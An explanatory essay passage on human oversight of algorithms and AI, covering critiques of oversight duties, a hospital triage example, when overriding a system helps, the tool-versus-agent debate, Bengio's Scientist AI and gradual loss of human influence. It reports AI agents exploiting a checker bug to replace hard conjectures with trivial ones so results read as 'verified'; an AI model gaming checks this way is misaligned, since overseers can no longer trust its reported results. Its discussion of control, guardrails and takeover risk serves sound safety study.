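Complaining has its own risks. A magistrate judge ordered Phillips to explain why the court should not declare him a vexatious litigant, a designation that could restrict his right to file further lawsuits (U.S. District Court for the District of Nevada, *Order to Show Cause*).

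### The argument that oversight duties make things worse

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) reviews 41 policies that rely on human oversight. Some restrict decisions made solely by machine, some stress that officials may depart from the algorithm, and some require human input to be meaningful. Green argues that people mostly can't do what these policies expect, and that the policies therefore legitimise faulty or controversial systems, because an agency can answer objections by pointing to the person in charge.

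The evidence for the first step is strong but not uniform. The students in Skitka's study mostly followed wrong directives, but judges in Utah rejected most recommendations for release. People can reject a system's advice, but they don't reliably do so when the advice is wrong.

The second step is harder to test, because nobody knows which systems agencies would have abandoned if they could not have promised oversight. *State v. Loomis* shows how this step can happen, since the court relied on written warnings to judges without evidence that judges who read them give the score the right weight.

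An experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre supports Green on discrimination, one of the harms that oversight is supposed to prevent. In *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul et al., 2025), 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with AI recommendations. Some received recommendations from a system that discriminated, and others from one programmed to be fair. They were equally likely to follow either system, so their oversight did not prevent the discrimination. The fair system led to less gender bias, though participants' own biases still affected their choices. In interviews afterwards, participants said they put their company's interests ahead of fairness, and the researchers concluded that overseers need guidance on when to override the AI.

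Discrimination can be invisible in a single case. Suppose a system compares 100 pairs of equally qualified applicants, each pair a man and a woman, and recommends the man in 65 of them. A recruiter who sees three pairs a week has nothing to object to, because each recommendation looks reasonable on its own. Someone who counts all 100 can see the problem at once. An employer that makes only the recruiter responsible for preventing discrimination has given the duty to someone who lacks the information to carry it out.

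That person may still take the blame. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares human operators to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. When an automated system fails, the nearest human takes the blame, even if they had little control, and the system's reputation survives. Elish's cases include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the crash of Air France flight 447. Public accounts of both focused more on the operators' errors than on the confusing systems they were using. Detroit's police chief similarly blamed the detective, not the software, for Robert Williams's arrest.

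The human is not always blamed, and sometimes the blame is deserved. The detective in Detroit had a printed warning and could have looked for other evidence. Legal protection varies by profession. A doctor who follows a wrong recommendation can face a malpractice claim even if the hospital allowed two minutes for the decision. Parlade would have been immune even if she had ignored the file.

### Replies to the critics

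Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence*, accepts that overseers are unreliable but thinks institutions can allow for it. Democracies don't assume that officials are wise or honest, so they make them give reasons, limit their terms and let courts review their actions. Laux proposes similar principles for oversight, including written justification, collective decisions, limited mandates and transparency. He also separates people who help make a decision from people who correct it afterwards, because the two roles fail for different reasons. A recruiter choosing between two applicants needs time and independent evidence, while an auditor looking for discrimination needs data on all the applicants and should not depend on the recruiter's manager for promotion.

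Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, object to the assumption that adding a person to a machine combines the strengths of both. The combination can have problems neither had alone, so they want lawmakers to regulate the whole arrangement of person, machine and workplace. They also identify nine purposes a human can serve, only one of which is correcting errors. A person may be there to take over in an emergency, explain the decision, slow the process down or treat the people concerned with dignity. A claimant may reasonably want a human to hear their case even if the human is no more accurate than the system. But an agency that keeps an official for this reason should not count them as a safeguard against errors.

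These replies counter the conclusion that oversight duties are useless, but not most of Green's criticism. Green's remedy is also institutional. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using it at all, show evidence that the proposed oversight works, and submit both the justification and the evidence to public review. The main disagreement is about what to do while that evidence is missing. Green would keep the system out of use, whereas the AI Act lets a deployer start using it with a description of the oversight and monitor the results.

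Green's default makes more sense where a wrong decision does serious and irreversible harm, as in decisions about detention. For a tool that suggests which pothole to repair first, waiting for a trial would do more harm than the tool's mistakes. The researcher Johannes Walter, quoted in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, warns that many people treat oversight as a panacea and stop worrying about the AI once a human is overseeing it. A deployer can guard against this by giving each duty to somebody with the power to perform it and deciding in advance what counts as failure.

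### A worked allocation for an emergency department

Suppose a public hospital in the EU buys software that suggests how urgently each emergency patient needs care, from level 1 (immediately) to level 5. A triage nurse makes the decision. The AI Act lists emergency triage among its high-risk uses, so the hospital plans to meet Articles 26, 27 and 86 by December 2027.

Gaube and colleagues divide oversight into three layers. People in the first layer watch individual outputs and can correct them before they do harm. People in the second look for patterns across many cases and change the system or the way staff work. People in the third enforce legal and contractual duties. The hospital appoints people to all three layers and assigns decisions about money and staffing to the managers who control those resources.

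| Who | Duty | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Provider | Hide the suggested level until the nurse records one; disclose which patients the system misjudges; give notice of updates | Test results for each patient group |
| Hospital board | Approve the system only if nurses do at least as well with it as without it | Published impact assessment, including the test results |
| Operations manager | Provide enough triage nurses for the expected arrivals | Minutes per patient, hour by hour |
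| Triage nurse | Assess the patient first; give a short reason for the final level | Both levels and the reason in the record |
| Shift leader | Switch the system off when it seems faulty, without asking permission | Log of stoppages |
| Clinical safety officer | Test nurses with wrong suggestions; re-review low-urgency cases | Quarterly report to the board |
| Compliance officer | Keep logs; inform patients; answer requests for explanations; report incidents | Dated records of each |

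The operations manager's duty must specify how many nurses to provide. If a nurse takes five minutes to assess a patient and one more to compare levels and write a reason, one nurse can triage ten patients an hour. On evenings when 15 arrive each hour, the work takes 90 minutes, so the manager has to provide a second nurse. With only one, each patient would get four minutes, less than the assessment alone takes. If the second nurse is ill, the shift leader can move a colleague from elsewhere or switch the software off. Switching it off saves a minute per patient, but one nurse would still need 75 minutes to assess each hour's arrivals.

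The clinical safety officer tests nurses on closed cases. If 40 nurses each assess nine cases a quarter that contain wrong suggestions, the hospital gets 360 results, about enough to estimate how often the team as a whole rejects wrong suggestions. Some of these suggestions should understate urgency, because a patient rated too low may wait for hours without anyone reassessing them. The board decides beforehand the minimum acceptable rejection rate and how long managers have to reach it before the hospital suspends the system. The safety officer reports directly to the board because the operations manager saves money by employing fewer nurses and has a reason to dislike bad results.

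Suppose a 68-year-old woman then arrives with nausea and back pain. The nurse records level 2, the system suggests level 4, and the nurse changes the level to 4. The woman is having a heart attack and waits three hours. Responsibility depends on what the records show:

- If 20 patients arrived that hour and one nurse was on duty, the operations manager failed to provide the time, or the board failed to provide the money.
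- If the provider knew that the system underrated heart attacks in older women and didn't disclose it, the provider is responsible for that.
- If the safety officer had reported the same pattern and the board kept the system running, the board is responsible.
- If the nurse had six minutes and a clear warning about such patients, and lowered the level without giving a reason, the nurse has to answer for that choice.

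More than one of these may be true. The hospital should agree on the list with everyone named on it before using the system with any patient, because after a death the others will all have a reason to blame the nurse.

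## Whether the limit holds for systems more capable than their users

The triage nurse can be held responsible for a decision because a nurse with enough time can recognise some of the software's wrong suggestions. If the software were right far more often than any nurse, rejecting its answers would usually make triage worse, so it would be reasonable for nurses to defer to it. But a nurse who always defers places no limit on the software, and the hospital might as well let it assign the urgency levels itself.

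### When an override helps

Suppose a doctor answers a type of yes-or-no question correctly 80% of the time, a system does so 95% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. In 100 cases, on average, the system is right and the doctor wrong in 19, and the doctor is right and the system wrong in four. The system is therefore right in about 83% of their disagreements. A doctor who overrides it every time they disagree would replace 19 right answers with wrong ones and correct four errors.

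Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, shows when an override is justified. If the system's accuracy is q, the odds that its answer is right start at q ÷ (1 − q), which is 19 to 1 at 95% accuracy and 99 to 1 at 99%. Evidence against the answer divides those odds by L, which is how many times more often such evidence turns up when the system is wrong than when it is right. The override is probably correct only if L is greater than the starting odds. The doctor's contrary opinion has an L of 4 (80% ÷ 20%). But if the doctor notices that the system has read another patient's record, L can exceed 99, because that almost never happens when the answer is right.

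A reviewer who improves a weak system's answers can therefore make a strong system's answers worse. The table covers 10,000 hypothetical yes-or-no cases in which the reviewer corrects 60% of the system's wrong answers and mistakenly rejects 1% of its right ones.

| System's accuracy | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers rejected | Net change in right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 600 | 90 | +510 |
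| 99% | 60 | 99 | −39 |
| 99.9% | 6 | about 100 | about −94 |

Chess players went through all three stages in "advanced chess", where a person and a chess program play as a team. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the writer Gwern Branwen recounts that grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later the program did most of the playing, and people chose among its suggestions. From around 2007, teams increasingly won because the humans on the other team made mistakes, such as clicking on the wrong square. Some doctors and bail judges may have reached a similar stage on some tasks, since the doctors score lower with a system than the system scores alone, and the judges become less accurate by overriding an algorithm.

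An override can still make sense when one possible mistake would do much more harm than the other. Suppose a 99% accurate system recommends sending a patient home and the doctor, who is right 80% of the time, disagrees. The odds are about 25 to 1 that the system is right. If wrongly sending the patient home would do more than 25 times as much harm as an unnecessary night in hospital, the doctor should keep the patient in, despite probably being mistaken. A hospital could make this a rule by letting staff freely override the system when they choose the more cautious option. The rule wouldn't help a judge choosing between detention and release, because either mistake can be grave.

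All these calculations also take the system's accuracy as known, and a record of 99% on ordinary patients says little about a new disease.

### The debate about tools and agents

In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued that people could get most of the benefits of advanced AI from systems that only inform them. He was criticising the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit worried about superintelligent agents with flawed goals. His example, in a passage reposted as *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, was Google Maps, which works out routes better than any person but leaves the driver to choose one. *Tools versus agents* quotes his definitions. A *tool* calculates which action would best achieve some aim, then explains that action and its likely effects to the user. An *agent* makes the same calculation and carries out the action. Programmers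 can usually separate the calculation from the action, so Karnofsky thought people should picture advanced AI as a tool by default.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Singularity Institute, replied that explaining a plan is harder than it sounds. A program has to choose among possible explanations, so it needs some measure of a good one. If the measure is how satisfied the user feels, a comforting falsehood may score well. People also can't confirm some answers, such as a claim that a certain DNA sequence will produce a protein that cures cancer, however clearly the system presents them. Yudkowsky also doubted that tools were the natural default, since most software acts without the user's approval, as a car's does when it adjusts the fuel mixture.

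Branwen added that competition would turn tools into agents even if tools worked. If human review takes half of a process's time, speeding up everything else can at most double the overall speed. A trading firm that keeps the reviewer will lose to one that doesn't. Branwen also expected agents to be more intelligent, because a system that can choose which data to study, which experiment to run and how long to think will learn more than one that takes whatever it is given. An agent can act as a tool by only answering questions, so in principle the best agent is at least as capable as the best tool, though this doesn't show that it would be as safe.

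Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) defended limited systems on other grounds. He objected that researchers had been picturing advanced AI as a single mind pursuing goals. He proposed thinking of it as a collection of services that each perform a bounded task, such as translating a text or designing a circuit. Together, these services could reach superintelligent performance and develop new services without any one system needing an open-ended goal. People might still build agents, but progress wouldn't depend on them.

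### What the spread of agents bears out

Branwen's economic prediction has held up best. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report mostly by Google DeepMind researchers, mentions AI systems that converted 500,000 lines of code from one programming language to another in under two weeks. A person who spent ten seconds approving each line would have needed about 35 working weeks. Genewein and colleagues expect pressure for more autonomy to continue because human feedback is slow and expensive. Branwen acknowledged that regulation could delay agents, and regulation may be why courts and clinics still buy so many systems that only advise.

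Karnofsky was right that a system can be broadly capable without acting. The first popular chatbots could translate, write and pass exams, but they only returned text. He was also right that developers can separate calculating from acting, since they now use one model as either a chatbot or an agent by changing the software around it. But because only that software has to change, an answer-only design is easy to abandon. For example, a hospital whose system displays the name of a drug could connect it to the pharmacy in the next update.

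The evidence on the other predictions is less clear. Recent models have improved, as Branwen expected, as developers have trained them more heavily through trial and error and given them tools. But developers have also used far more computing power, and nobody has built an answer-only system with equal resources for comparison. Teams of agents divide work into bounded tasks, somewhat as Drexler described, but one general model often performs tasks he might have assigned to many specialised services.

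### Whether an answer is an action

Genewein and colleagues regard an oracle that keeps interacting with the world as an agent whose actions are text, although it has less control than other agents. Even if its only goal is to reduce its future prediction errors, it has an incentive to make the world and its users' questions more predictable.

*The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) treats agency as a matter of degree that depends on a system's intelligence, its affordances (what it is able to do) and its goal-directedness (whether it favors some outcomes over others). An answer-only design restricts affordances but doesn't rule out goals. As *Computing with Agentic Oracles* (2026) explains, a system can break a goal into parts, evaluate its progress, revise its plan and decide when to stop, while the person who asked the question sees only a response.

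Limiting a system to answering questions offers real protection if users check the answers carefully. But if users always defer to the system, they will do whatever it writes, and safety depends on whether the system has goals and whether its answers are good.

### Scientist AI: a predictor without goals

Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who shared the 2018 Turing Award, is trying to build a highly intelligent system that has no goals. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) named it *Scientist AI* in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. It would explain what it observes instead of acting in the world to imitate or please people. They hoped researchers would use it to speed up science and build more capable AI safely, and that developers would use it to block harmful actions by AI agents.

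LawZero, Bengio's nonprofit, set out the formal safety argument in July 2026. In that paper, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, describe a *predictor* that estimates how likely a statement is to be true, given other statements. Its training would work as follows:

1. Software attributes each claim in the training data to its source. "The Earth is flat" becomes "this person wrote that the Earth is flat", which is true whatever shape the Earth is. Only direct measurements, program outputs and proofs count as facts.
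2. The predictor learns to explain why people made these claims. Each explanation has to include a probability that the claim is true, so the predictor must estimate the facts and can't just imitate the speaker.
3. Training pushes the predictor's answers towards the *Bayesian posterior*, written Pₙ(y | x). This is the probability of y given x after starting with a broad range of theories and weighting each by how well it explains the n items of data.
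4. Training never rewards the predictor for what happens after people see its answers. Bengio and his co-authors call this *consequence invariance*.

The fourth rule separates the predictor from a chatbot trained on users' approval. A medical system rewarded whenever doctors accept its advice may learn to give agreeable advice, whereas the predictor would get no reward for agreement. When somebody asks the predictor a question, separate software would also have it estimate how likely the answer is to cause harm, and would withhold the answer if the risk exceeded a threshold people had set.

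### What the safety argument proves

The central theorem limits the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor, meaning one whose probability of causing a specified harm exceeds a chosen threshold even with the guardrail in place:

chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of predictors that would be dangerous among those picked at random before training that fit the data about equally well. C is the largest factor by which training could multiply that share.

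Suppose a harmful plan succeeds only if the predictor gets 40 particular safety questions wrong, and a randomly picked predictor has an even chance of getting each one wrong. About one in a trillion predictors would get all 40 wrong. If training multiplied that share by at most a million, the chance of a dangerous predictor would be no more than about one in a million.

These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones. Bengio and colleagues prove that the inequality follows from their assumptions, but the arguments that C and R are small are less formal. R should be small because serious harm requires many coordinated errors. C should be small because training never rewards the predictor for the consequences of its answers, and so doesn't push it towards those errors. The argument also requires that nobody chose the data or the starting theories to steer the outcome.

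LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), which announced the paper, calls the result a formal case that rests on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee. The result covers hidden goals in the predictor, but not deliberate misuse or honest mistakes. A hospital using the predictor would therefore still face the problem of deference. If the predictor had too little data on a rare disease, it could give a wrong answer without any hidden goal, and doctors who knew even less would follow it. The theorem also doesn't limit the predictor's influence, which would probably grow as people learned that it was honest.

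According to the paper's abstract, the guarantees also "do not preclude the use of the Predictor as part of an agentic system". Bengio intends to use it that way. In an April 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, he explained that one can ask an honest predictor how likely each action is to achieve a goal safely, then choose actions based on the answers. He hopes to extend the guarantees to such an agent by training the part that proposes actions together with the part that estimates their harm, so that the first doesn't learn to exploit the second's errors. The July paper doesn't cover that extension.

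### Objections to Scientist AI

*Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* repeats Yudkowsky's worry about plans, pointing out that if someone asks how to cure cancer, the honest answer might include building an agent to do it. The guardrail is meant to catch such answers by estimating the harm of releasing them, but it can do this only if the predictor foresees the harm. The theorem also offers no protection if a user deliberately removes the guardrail.

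The same critic doubts that a system can learn what causes what without acting. Ice cream sales and drownings rise together, but only an intervention or some prior assumption can establish that neither causes the other. Bengio replied in the interview that the training data can include records of other people's experiments and actions. The predictor could also estimate which new experiment would be most informative, and people could run it. This meets the objection in principle, since a system can learn from a randomised trial that someone else ran. The competitive disadvantage remains, because an agent that runs its own experiments may learn faster.

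*A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary* makes a more basic criticism of a related proof about the guardrail, which is that the guarantee assumes an adequate model of the world, and nobody can verify that assumption without already having much of the knowledge the guarantee was supposed to provide. The July paper concedes a similar point, that its theorems don't settle whether the data contain enough information to recognise a danger. As a partial remedy, Bengio proposes that the predictor estimate its own uncertainty, so that the software can refuse to answer when the uncertainty is too great. This helps with dangers the predictor can identify as poorly understood, but not with those it doesn't represent at all.

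Rob Wiblin, the interviewer, said critics also think Scientist AI may arrive too late. At the time, LawZero had raised about $35 million from philanthropy, while Bengio expected a full-scale model to cost billions. He therefore wants to start by retraining existing models, which is much cheaper but loses the mathematical guarantee. He also expects Scientist AI to reason better than current models. LawZero plans to test this by training small models from scratch and comparing them with ordinary models of the same size.

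### Answers people can check without trusting the system

For some questions, users can check an answer instead of having to choose between deferring to it and overriding it. An AI system can write a mathematical proof in a formal language such as Lean, and a much simpler program can check that every step follows from the rules. The check works regardless of how the system found the proof or how much cleverer it is than the reader. *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI* (2017) proposed studying mathematical software as a limited kind of oracle, partly to learn about the problems of more powerful ones. Genewein and colleagues list a proposed Lean proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which concerns how much faster quantum computers can be, among recent AI results.

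A reliable checker makes a poor system useful. If only 10% of a system's attempted proofs are valid and it makes 20 independent attempts, there is an 88% chance that at least one will pass. A doctor couldn't do the same with 20 prognoses, because the doctor would have no way to check which one was right. Fornasiere and his co-authors use this idea in Scientist AI, where one component freely generates explanations and a more trustworthy one evaluates them.

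However, the checker has to work, and people have to confirm that the formal statement means what they think it does. Genewein and his co-authors describe an experiment in which AI agents tried to prove increasingly hard conjectures. A bug in the checking software let them replace a hard problem with a trivial one, and the practice spread among the agents, although some objected and tried to alert the organisers. A mathematician who read only the word "verified" would have believed the agents had solved the original problem.

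A single prognosis has no equivalent check. If a system gives a patient a 30% chance of surviving and the patient survives, the hospital still can't tell whether the forecast was good. It can check many forecasts together, but only after the outcomes are known, and acting on a forecast can change the outcome. For answers that experts can verify at some expense, a deployer can check a random sample. If 300 sampled answers contain no errors, the true error rate is probably below 1%, though only for questions like those in the sample.

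Only part of a legal judgment can be checked. A clerk can confirm that a case exists and contains the quoted passage, but no procedure can confirm that the case should decide the present dispute. If a system argues better than the judge, the judge may be unable to tell a correct argument from a merely persuasive one. Courts could therefore rely on a far more capable system to find precedents before they could rely on it to weigh them.

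When nobody can check the answer, a deployer can still restrict which answers the system can give. *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* (2017) describes a *low-bandwidth oracle*, which can only choose from a short list of answers that people already consider safe. If a hospital lets a system choose among four antibiotics that a pharmacist has approved for a particular patient, a doctor who always follows the system's choice can do only limited harm. But the system can never suggest a better treatment that the pharmacist didn't think of.

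### Losing influence gradually

Even if every answer is honest and accurate, people may lose control of what their institutions do. Jan Kulveit and colleagues argued in 2025 that this could happen without any AI system seizing power. Governments, companies and cultures serve people's interests partly because they depend on people as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers. As AI takes over more of these roles, institutions have less need to keep people satisfied, and people have less power to object. These changes can reinforce each other. For example, a company that needs few workers can use its profits to lobby for favorable laws.

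Answer-only systems could contribute to this. Suppose a benefits agency finds that decisions get worse when officials override the AI's answers, so it tells them to stop. It then has no reason to replace officials who retire. A few years later, ministers ask the AI which rules to change, because nobody in the agency still knows how the rules affect claimants. Each step may be sensible given the evidence, and claimants may get more accurate decisions throughout. But if the government later wants a benefits system that the public considers fairer, it may have nobody left who could design one or judge whether it works.

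One reply is that the process will be slow enough to manage. Genewein and his co-authors cite Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's view that advanced AI may be a "normal technology", with effects no greater than the internet's and slow enough for societies to adapt. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect controlling AI to become a growing share of human work. If so, the agency's officials would test the system and set its limits instead of deciding claims, and people would keep their influence at a higher level.

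Slow change gives people time to respond, but it can also make a loss of control harder to notice. The reply is convincing only if people in the new supervisory jobs have real power and a source of knowledge other than the system. Bengio also warns that whoever controls a very capable system could use it to dominate everyone else. He now thinks this is probably more likely than people losing control of AI by accident, and he wants groups of countries to share control under a treaty.

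An individual agency can at least find out whether it could still stop relying on the system. Besides testing its staff on unaided cases, it could run one office without the system for a week each year and estimate the cost of running every office that way. If that cost rises each year, the agency is losing the ability to reject the system's answers, even if its officials still have the legal right to reject them.
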